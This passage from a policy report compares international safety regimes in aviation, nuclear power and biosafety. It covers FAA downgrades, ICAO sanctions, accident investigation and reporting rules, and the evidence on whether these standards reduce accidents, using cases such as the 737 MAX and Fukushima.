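Mexico had far more to lose from an American downgrade than Thailand did, because the United States is by far its airlines' largest foreign market. The FAA reassessed the Mexican regulator between October 2020 and February 2021 and found that it fell short of ICAO's minimum standards in several areas. The FAA announced Mexico's downgrade to Category 2 on 25 May 2021 (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021). Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on those flights under their own names. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, so Mexican airlines risked losing passengers to them while the rating lasted.

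Mexico signed agreements for technical help, and the FAA sent teams of experts several times over the next two years. The Mexican congress also amended the country's aviation law in 2023. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023, nearly 28 months after the downgrade, according to *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

### The Chicago Convention's unused sanctions

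The Chicago Convention provides for penalties, but only at the end of a formal dispute. If negotiation fails, either state can take the dispute to ICAO's Council under Article 84. If the Council rules that an airline is not complying with the final decision, Article 87 obliges every member state to close its airspace to that airline. Article 88 directs the Assembly to suspend the voting rights of a state in default.

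ICAO is not known to have used either sanction. States have lost their votes under a different article for not paying their dues, but not for breaking safety rules. Governments seldom bring disputes to the Council, partly because its members are states with their own interests. Most of the cases they have brought were settled or stalled.

The Council decided a dispute on its merits for the first time in May 2025, in a case brought by Australia and the Netherlands. It found that Russia had broken the Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine almost eleven years earlier, in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, and under Article 86 the appeal suspends the decision until the court rules.

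### Russia's double registration

In 2022 Russia openly broke a basic rule of the Convention. Russian airlines were leasing more than 400 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, from foreign companies. Many were registered in Bermuda and Ireland, which issued their certificates of airworthiness. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, EU sanctions required European lessors to end their leases. Bermuda suspended its certificates on 12 March because it could no longer be confident that the aircraft were safe.

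Two days later President Putin signed a law that let airlines put the aircraft on the Russian register without the owners' consent and without first removing the aircraft from the foreign register. Under Article 18 of the Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state. This matters for safety because one government has to be responsible for each aircraft's condition. Russian officials replied that the sanctions had cut off spare parts and were themselves a danger to passengers.

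ICAO declared a significant safety concern about Russia in June 2022 and called on it to end the double registration of aircraft. The Assembly repeated the demand that autumn. At the same session, Russia fell six votes short of re-election to the Council, where it had long held a seat. It failed again in 2025. No state began a dispute that could have led to a ban under Article 87.

The EU added 21 Russian airlines to its list in April 2022, and the FAA moved Russia to Category 2 the same month. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* reports that the FAA gave no specific reasons beyond failure to meet ICAO standards. Neither measure changed much in practice, because the EU and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the war.

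The aircraft's owners had more effect on where Russia could fly them. In June 2022 a Sri Lankan court briefly stopped an Aeroflot airliner from leaving Colombo after an Irish lessor sued. Russian airlines had good reason to keep disputed aircraft at home and fly others abroad. From 2023 Russian insurers paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle some lessors' claims, which ended the ownership dispute over those aircraft, while the rest kept flying inside Russia.

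### Closing Soviet-designed reactors

Nuclear power has no sanction equivalent to freezing air routes, but in the 1990s the EU had leverage over Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, which had old reactors and had applied for membership. Lithuania's Ignalina plant used the same basic design as Chernobyl. Slovakia and Bulgaria had early Soviet pressurised-water reactors without the strong containment building that surrounds most Western ones.

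Western governments had first tried grants, paying in 1993 and 1994 for safety improvements at Ignalina and at Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant in return for promises about closure. But the promises depended on conditions such as alternative power supplies, and the dates slipped. In 1999 the Commission made firm closure dates a practical condition for starting membership talks with the three countries. All three committed to dates before EU leaders agreed that December to open negotiations. The accession treaties later included these dates and an offer of money.

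| Plant | Reactors | Closed at the end of | Initial EU money in the accession terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | 2004 and 2009 | €285 million for 2004–2006 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 | 2006 and 2008 | €90 million for 2004–2006 |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | 4 | 2002 (two) and 2006 (two) | €210 million for 2007–2009 |

The EU kept paying after these first instalments. Its auditors later put total support for dismantling the reactors and replacing some of their electricity at about €3.8 billion up to 2020.

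The closure terms held even when they became unpopular. Ignalina had supplied most of Lithuania's electricity, and in a referendum in October 2008 nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep it open longer, though turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the Slovak government said it would restart a reactor it had closed days earlier. The Commission warned that this would break the accession treaty, and gas supplies resumed before Slovakia restarted the reactor.

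Bulgaria had the best case for complaint. It had spent heavily on Kozloduy's third and fourth reactors, and an IAEA team that visited in 2002 judged that their safety compared well with other plants of the same age. The EU had no detailed reactor standards of its own at the time, so it could not cite a common rule that the two reactors failed. Existing members had in effect decided which designs to accept from newcomers.

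### Referral to the Security Council

The IAEA can go beyond criticism only in safeguards cases. If its inspectors find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, Article XII of the agency's Statute provides for the Board of Governors both to call on the state to fix the breach and to report it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material the agency has supplied. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

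The outcome of a referral depends mostly on those five. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and from that December the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Board reported Syria in June 2011 for building a secret reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China had opposed the referral, and the Council did nothing. After North Korea's first referral, in 1993, the Council passed a resolution urging it to cooperate, but did not impose sanctions until the country tested a bomb in 2006.

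The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed a way to restore UN sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under Resolution 2231, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but had no veto over the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China said they did not recognise the sanctions, and the procedure had no way to make the two countries apply them.

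### Whether this is rule by the strong

Weaker states get something in return for complying, although the countries with the largest markets still judge everyone else. The FAA applies minimum standards that all ICAO members had a chance to influence, and a country that meets them gains access that its airlines could not negotiate alone. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a five-day audit that Kazakhstan needed to pass before its main airline, Air Astana, could fly to the United States. Thailand and Mexico also received help from foreign experts, and their passengers presumably benefit from better inspectors on domestic flights too.

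The American ratings do not simply follow alliances. The FAA kept Israel in Category 2 from 2008 until 2012, when Claims Journal (2012) reported its upgrade. Mexico, India and Thailand had close ties with the United States when the FAA downgraded them, and Malaysia lost its Category 1 rating in 2019. These cases are good evidence against crude favouritism, but weaker evidence that the FAA applies the same threshold everywhere, because it usually publishes only a country's category, not its detailed findings.

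The European list is harder to judge from outside. Most of the countries that have had all their airlines banned are in Africa, where critics have long complained that bans send passengers to European competitors. African states also have some of the lowest scores in ICAO's audits, which probably explains most of the pattern. In the 2026 survey, which did not include people in the listed countries, 75 per cent of Europeans trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence.

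Well-run airlines with weak regulators are hurt more. They can lose routes and partners because of their regulator's failings, which they cannot fix themselves and a small country may take many years to fix. The harm to airlines is partly deliberate, since it leads them to press their own government to act, but an airline in a poor country may go bankrupt before the failings are fixed.

The system is least fair when a powerful state is at fault. Mexico could not have frozen American airlines' routes without damaging its own tourist trade. Russia's size and large domestic market let it absorb penalties that would have ruined most national airlines, and it can veto Security Council action against it.

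Regulators in other large markets can put some pressure on even the strongest regulator. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the type on 11 March and the EU followed the next day, while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Boeing had to satisfy European and Chinese regulators separately before the MAX could return to service there, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

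## How accidents are reported and investigated

Aviation has the most complete international system for learning from accidents, although many reports are late or never appear. ICAO's rules ask for a final report within twelve months if possible. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, but Ethiopian investigators did not publish their final report until December 2022. In nuclear power, governments must warn other countries about an accident that may affect them. In biology, they must report dangerous outbreaks but have no general duty to report laboratory accidents.

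### Who investigates an air crash

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents have been in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention since 1951. Under the text reprinted by the French accident investigation bureau, BEA (2019), the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". The country where the aircraft crashed must open the investigation and is responsible for it, but can delegate the work to another country or a regional body. If the aircraft crashed on the high seas, the country that registered it takes charge. ICAO does not normally take part, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

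The country of registration, the airline's home country, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built can each appoint a representative to the investigation. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and join discussions about causes. They can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. A country whose citizens died can send an expert, who may visit the site and follow the investigation's progress but sees only the facts that the investigators have approved for release.

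In the Ethiopian case, the airline and the aircraft's registration were Ethiopian, and the United States took part because Boeing designed and built the aircraft there. France took part because its investigators read the flight recorders. Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft best, advised the American team, but their employer had a great deal to lose from the findings. Annex 13 deals with this conflict by giving the lead investigator control and forbidding the other participants to disclose findings without permission. If the lead country rejects another country's comments on the draft, the other country can have them appended to the final report. American investigators thought the Ethiopian draft included too little about the pilots' performance, and they published their comments themselves after Ethiopia left the latest version of them out of its report.

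| Step | Who is responsible | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to the other countries involved, and usually to ICAO | Country where the crash happened | As little delay as possible |
| Preliminary report | Investigating country | 30 days |
| Comments on the draft final report | Participating countries | 30 days, or 60 on request |
| Final report | Investigating country | 12 months if possible; otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary |
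| Reply to a safety recommendation | Country that receives it | 90 days |

The 2024 edition of Annex 13, summarised in IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), sets a 30-day limit for comments. The earlier limit was 60 days.

Investigators can recommend changes at any stage of an investigation. A government can reject a recommendation, but must explain why. If the fault lies in ICAO's own standards, investigators send the recommendation to ICAO. Any change then goes through the same drafting and voting as the tracking rules that followed MH370.

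The first Boeing 737 MAX crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, shows that a timely report may not prevent another crash. Indonesia's preliminary report appeared a month later and described how the aircraft's software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond. Boeing was still working on a software fix when the second aircraft crashed, less than five months after the first. Boeing then redesigned the software, and in December 2020 the US Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems.

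### Keeping investigators and courts apart

Annex 13 requires countries to keep the investigation separate from any proceedings about blame. Witness statements and cockpit recordings get special protection, because people may refuse to talk if they expect their words to be used in court. Before a court can use such a record, a designated authority must find that the court cannot establish an important fact without it, and then decide that using it matters more than the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

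The rule does not prevent prosecutions, and a complete ban on them would be hard to defend. An airline that knowingly flew a dangerous aircraft should not escape punishment just because its managers spoke to investigators first. The authority can therefore consider signs of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

Criminal inquiries can still obstruct safety investigations. After an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, British investigators complained that French judicial authorities had restricted their access to the wreckage. They had a right to take part in the investigation because Britain had helped build the aircraft. In 2010, a French court convicted Continental Airlines of manslaughter over a metal strip that had fallen from one of its aircraft onto the runway. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later.

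Most countries lack the separation that the annex requires. In audits to the end of 2024, ICAO found that only 41 per cent had effective measures to keep safety investigations separate from judicial ones, and only 44 per cent had an independent investigation authority. In countries without one, investigators may have to judge the work of the regulator that employs them.

### Late and missing reports

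IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of investigation reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with their obligations. The figure was 81 per cent for the Commonwealth of Independent States, which includes Russia, 78 per cent for North America, 75 per cent for Europe and 19 per cent for Africa. Africa's figure is so far below every other region's that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though Africa had only about eight accidents a year between 2021 and 2025 and a few reports could noticeably change its percentage.

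Lack of capacity probably explains much of the gap. According to ICAO, fewer than a quarter of its members have a thorough training programme for investigators, and many do not provide all the protective equipment they need. A small country may go years without a serious crash and see little reason to keep a permanent team, although it can share one with its neighbours. Only 38 per cent of states have an effective process for investigating serious incidents. These differ from accidents only in their result, according to the annex, so investigators can learn similar lessons from them without anyone having died.

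Some governments withhold accident reports even though they have capable investigators. China Eastern flight 5735 dived into a hillside in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. Three years later, China had not published a final report, and its regulator refused a request for information, saying that disclosure could endanger national security and social stability.

Under the current annex, if the responsible country neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, the countries with a right to take part can ask it in writing to hand the investigation over. If it does not reply within 30 days, they should investigate themselves. When a report is overdue, they can also ask to publish the safety issues they know about, and may treat no reply within 30 days as consent. Neither procedure gives them access to wreckage or recordings that a government refuses to release.

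### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

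The FAA created a reporting programme the following year. It asked NASA to collect the reports because it recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Anyone can use it. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half from airline and air taxi pilots. Private pilots and flight attendants sent most of the others, and air traffic controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent a few hundred.

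People who report get limited immunity, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA cannot use the report against them. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record that the person broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
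- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years; and
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

Pilots have some protection if they cross a runway by mistake and report it that week, but none if they cross it deliberately. A separate programme covers air traffic controllers. NASA sends reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

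Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and destroys the original. By 2021 there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many concern small hazards. NASA cannot order changes itself, but after one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical points in a flight.

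The number of reports does not show how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation encyclopedia article, warns against treating the database as a statistical sample. If reports of runway errors double, pilots may be making more errors or only be more willing to report them.

In 1979 aviation groups warned Congress that narrowing the original immunity would discourage reports. The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and has since received more than 10,000 in many months. More flights and online forms explain part of the increase, but limited immunity was evidently enough to keep people reporting. Britain started a similar system in 1982 and Canada in 1985, and ICAO's standards now call for voluntary reporting systems everywhere.

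### The duty to warn after a nuclear accident

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout and Sweden had asked for an explanation. The delay left other countries less time to move cattle indoors or warn people not to drink fresh milk.

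Governments adopted two treaties at a special session in Vienna five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The first, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), needed only three states to bring it into force and took effect on 27 October. It now has 127 parties. The second, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a country ask others for help, and they must promptly say whether they can provide it. The country that asks remains in charge on its own territory.

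The duty to notify applies if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The text published by the Centre for International Law requires the government to tell the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, and the measures it has taken to protect people. The IAEA passes the warning on to its members. Every party must keep a contact point available at all hours.

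The list of facilities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so it covers a submarine's reactor as well as a power station's. It does not include nuclear weapons. Governments "may" report accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would. China (1986), for example, declared that it would voluntarily report any other nuclear accident that might have radiological effects across a border. If the drafters had made these reports compulsory, the nuclear powers might have had to reveal where they kept or moved their weapons, and would probably have refused to join.

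A greater weakness of the treaty is that the country responsible for an accident decides whether it matters to other countries. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium at levels too low to harm people there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. The treaty gives the IAEA no right to inspect a suspected site.

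Governments also need a way to tell the public how serious an event is. In 1990 the IAEA and the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are called "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are called "accidents". In July 2008, officials temporarily banned fishing and the use of well water near Tricastin in France after a uranium leak that was rated level 1. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated level 7.

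National authorities rate their own nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, often before they know the full facts. Japan first rated Fukushima level 4, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the accident began, to 7. The rating is therefore a poor guide to what neighbouring countries should do in the first days, when they need radiation measurements and weather forecasts more than a rating.

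### Outbreaks and laboratory accidents

WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had concealed the first months of the SARS epidemic. The regulations are binding and have 197 parties. A government must assess a suspicious outbreak and notify WHO if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox.

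Article 6 of the amended International Health Regulations, as published by the Council of the EU, gives governments 24 hours to notify WHO of a possible international health emergency. The 24 hours start when the government finishes assessing the event, so a slow assessment delays the report. India, the United States and New Zealand proposed limiting the assessment to 48 hours (WHO, 2023), but the adopted article contains no such limit. An annex sets a weaker requirement, that countries be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

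WHO can follow up news reports and ask a government to confirm them without waiting for an official notice. On 31 December 2019 its staff noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January.

The amended International Health Regulations have been in force since 19 September 2025, according to WHO. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee of governments will discuss how well the regulations are working, but it cannot punish anyone. As with ICAO's standards, amendments bind every government that does not object in time. Eleven governments objected, including the United States, Germany and Canada. Seven of the eleven said they needed their parliaments' approval first.

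The International Health Regulations cover outbreaks whatever their origin, so a government would have to report one that began with a laboratory leak if it met the criteria for notification. They do not require reports of laboratory accidents as such, so if a researcher catches a dangerous virus at work and infects nobody else, the government may have nothing to notify. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria through its exhaust because it had used expired disinfectant. More than 10,000 people tested positive, but the disease rarely passes between people, so the risk of international spread was low, even though laboratories elsewhere could have learned from the mistake.

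The Cartagena Protocol provides a narrow exception. If a release of modified organisms may spread across a border and cause significant harm, the government must warn the countries likely to be affected. Some countries also have their own reporting rules, such as the US rules for select agents, but these do not require a government to tell anyone abroad.

### Why governments promise to report and then stay silent

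Governments adopted the notification treaty five months after Chernobyl and the more general safety treaty eight years after. One reason the notification treaty came sooner is that a promise to report requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident, while a strict design rule can immediately force it to rebuild or close a plant. Any country could also be downwind of another's accident, so even governments with reactors gain from the promise. The negotiators could also build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting in 1985.

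After an accident, the people who must decide whether to report it often have the most to lose from doing so. Some fear prosecution or claims for damages. Others fear embarrassment, which can distort information inside a government before it reaches any international agency. Chernobyl's managers at first sent their superiors radiation readings far below the true levels, so the Soviet government did not immediately have the information it should have been giving neighbouring countries.

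A country that reports an outbreak promptly and honestly can still lose tourists and other business, and no agency can protect it from that loss in the way NASA's system can protect a pilot from a fine. In November 2021 South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days Britain and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Under the health regulations, such measures should be no more restrictive than necessary, but governments have wide discretion. The recent amendments only let WHO's director-general help the countries concerned talk to each other.

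The risk of detection by outsiders may do more than immunity from punishment to make governments report accidents. A missing airliner is impossible to hide, and instruments abroad will detect a large radioactive release from a reactor. Laboratory accidents are much easier to conceal. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military cause until 1992.

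## Whether the standards have reduced accidents

Of the three fields, only aviation has enough recorded accidents to calculate a reliable rate. A passenger's risk of dying on a flight has fallen by about 97 per cent since the late 1960s and 1970s, though it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to international standards. Major nuclear accidents are too rare to show a trend, and nobody knows how many laboratory accidents happen.

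The best evidence would compare accident figures from before and after a standard was introduced, in countries that adopted it and similar countries that did not. Few such comparisons exist because almost every country belongs to ICAO. The Soviet Union stayed out until 1970, but it kept most of its airline crashes secret. Researchers tend instead to compare countries or airlines that follow the standards to different degrees, but these usually differ in other ways too.

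### The fall in deaths from flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measure safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. MIT News' *Study* gives their estimates, which count deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
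| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times, in a shorter period |

Flying was already getting about twice as safe every decade before ICAO made its audits compulsory in 1999. The largest improvement came in 2008–2017, soon after ICAO started publishing audit results and the EU started banning airlines. That timing fits the idea that pressure on weak regulators saved lives, but airlines were also replacing old aircraft in those years. Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA. The effects of technology and standards are hard to separate, because ICAO's rules require airliners to carry some of the equipment that made them safer, such as collision avoidance systems.

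ICAO counted 85 accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, down from 95 accidents in 2024. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, or 0.11 per million departures. Deaths nevertheless rose from 296 to 387, because an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad in June, killing 260 people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 19 of them were on the ground.

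Comparisons between single years are weak evidence of a trend. The accident rate in 2023 was 1.87 per million departures, according to ICAO (2025), so the rate in 2025 was lower than in 2024 but higher than in 2023. Chance alone could explain the drop from ten fatal accidents to four. If the underlying risk produced an average of seven fatal accidents a year, about one year in six would have four or fewer, and about one in six would have ten or more.

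The airlines' association, IATA, includes charter and cargo flights but leaves out accidents with only minor damage. It counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, twice ICAO's figure. In IATA's data, the fatal accident rate also improved, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate for all accidents has barely moved, averaging 1.27 per million flights over the past five years and 1.31 over the past ten (IATA (2026)). Inflation may hide some progress. IATA counts damage that costs more than $1 million to repair, a threshold it has not raised since 2005, so its figures now include less serious accidents than before.

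### Do countries that comply have fewer deaths?

*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) examined whether ICAO member states' fatality rates were related to their compliance with ICAO standards. It used negative binomial regression, which suits counts such as deaths that are zero in most countries and very high in a few. It found that fatality rates varied with compliance, and also with a country's GDP and population. Spence's earlier thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), reported that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

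This makes it less likely that compliance is only a sign of wealth. But a government that enforces aviation rules well probably does other things well too, such as maintaining runways and forecasting the weather, so a high compliance score may partly measure general competence. *Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, covers airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and takes account of each airline's finances. Airlines had better safety records if their home country had stronger law enforcement, stricter legal regulation and better air transport infrastructure. A bad crash may also push a government to improve its oversight, which would make compliance look less useful than it is.

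IATA's audits of airlines raise a similar problem. In 2025, airlines that had passed its operational safety audit, known as IOSA, had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. From 2005 to 2023, the rates were 1.40 and 3.49, according to IATA (2023), which used the figures to urge regulators to rely on its audit.

Airlines choose whether to apply for the audit, and those that do are likely to be safer already. An airline must be on the IOSA register to belong to IATA, and the audit is also the established standard for code-sharing (IATA, 2026). An airline that wants international partners therefore has a strong reason to apply, while a small domestic carrier has much less. Small carriers are also more likely to fly turboprops, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets in 2025. Aircraft type does not explain all the variation in accident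 rates, since African airlines had 5.37 accidents per million jet flights over the past five years and European ones had 1.16.

Some of the gap depends on how IATA classifies a crash. In May 2018 an old Boeing 737 crashed in Havana while flying for Cubana, an IATA member, and killed 112 people. Cubana had leased the aircraft and its crew from Global Air, which was not on the register, so IATA did not count the crash against audited airlines (Security Magazine). But passengers care about who operates their flight, and the audit misses this if it lets an airline hire an unaudited company.

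### Stronger tests

The evidence is better for some individual rules. After the TWA crash near Dulles airport in 1974, the United States required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such crashes then fell sharply among American airlines but continued in countries where fewer aircraft had the device. This comparison is fairly convincing, because the aircraft and crews were otherwise similar. The credit belongs first to an American rule, but ICAO later adopted its own standard, which spread the device to countries that might have taken much longer to require it.

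The effect of enforcement is harder to test. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) tried to assess the EU's list of banned airlines, partly with data from inspections of foreign aircraft at airports. Inspectors check up to 53 items, such as licences, safety equipment and the condition of the aircraft. The average ratio of faults to inspections fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in February 2018. Countries on the list had worse results than average, and countries that came off the list had improved their results beforehand.

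The Commission concluded that the list had worked, but the falling ratio is weak evidence for this. A banned airline stops landing in Europe, so European inspectors no longer see its faults, even if it has repaired nothing. The Commission also relied heavily on interviews and surveys, and its three case studies (Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia) were all countries that had got off the list. Kazakh officials and airlines credited the ban with making air safety a political priority. By June 2018 seven countries had left the list, while several added in 2006 were still on it.

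A stronger study would compare a country's accident rates before and after a ban with those of similar countries that avoided one. But most countries have so few crashes that even a large benefit might not be detectable for decades.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States scores well above average in ICAO's audits, and other countries had long trusted its regulator. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed that a serious design fault could get past that regulator.

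No regulator has enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. The FAA therefore authorises the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf, which is called delegated certification. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move that part by 0.6 degrees at a time and worked only at high speed. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor.

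The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. At Boeing's request, they had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to avoid a requirement for simulator training, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to introduce. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

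On both flights a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and the crews lost control. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying. The MAX had made roughly 650,000 flights by the time regulators grounded it, so its fatal accident rate was about three per million, more than ten times the average IATA reports for 2012–2016.

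Foreign regulators had mostly accepted the FAA's approval of American designs after limited checks of their own. This saved much duplicated work, but it also let one regulator's mistake put the MAX into service in dozens of countries. Many of those countries grounded it before the FAA did. European regulators then reviewed the flight controls themselves and sent their own test pilots to fly the aircraft. They cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and added their own conditions. They also said they would examine future American designs more closely.

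An ICAO audit would probably not have caught the fault, because auditors do not repeat a regulator's engineering work. The manufacturer had also misled the regulator.

### Fukushima

Japan also looked like a strong performer when it reported in 2010 that it was carrying out the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Hibbs points out that the treaty covers all the general factors behind the Fukushima accident a year later: siting, design, regulation and emergency preparedness.

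On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and the plant's diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami at least 13 metres high reached the plant, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. The water flooded most of the generators and the equipment that distributed their power, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

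When engineers designed the plant in the 1960s, they assumed a maximum tsunami of about 3 metres. The owner, TEPCO, had raised this to about 6 metres by 2009. But in 2008 its engineers used a government panel's forecast of where large earthquakes might occur to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the forecast and asked for more study instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit.

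Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the treaty's rule on independence. An IAEA team reviewed the arrangement in 2007, concluded that the regulator was in effect independent, and suggested only that Japanese law make this clearer. The team judged the arrangement by its formal procedures and missed how reluctant the regulator was to challenge the companies it regulated.

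Plant owners could make better decisions under the same national rules. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of similar height, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, and its reactors shut down safely.

Major nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether the Convention has made nuclear power safer. When it came into force in 1996, the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 8,000 years and had two major accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and at Chernobyl. They have run for about 12,000 more years since then and had one, at Fukushima. At the earlier rate, about three would have been expected, but chance alone would produce one or none about a fifth of the time. If each of the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima counts as a separate accident, the improvement disappears. Hibbs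 thinks the Convention may have raised countries' aspirations but writes that its success "can't really be quantified".

### Why laboratories have no accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of how much activity took place. Aviation has both, since crashes are hard to hide and airlines record every flight. Nobody has a complete list of the laboratories that handle pathogens, and most countries do not publish laboratory accidents. Many laboratory infections also go unnoticed. For example, a technician who works with *Salmonella* and gets a stomach illness may have caught it in the laboratory or from food.

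Researchers therefore collect the cases that become public. In 2023, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Microbe* that between 2000 and 2021, 309 people had laboratory infections, eight of whom died, and pathogens escaped from laboratories 16 times. These are minimum figures, and a country that requires laboratories to report accidents will seem to have more of them than one that does not.

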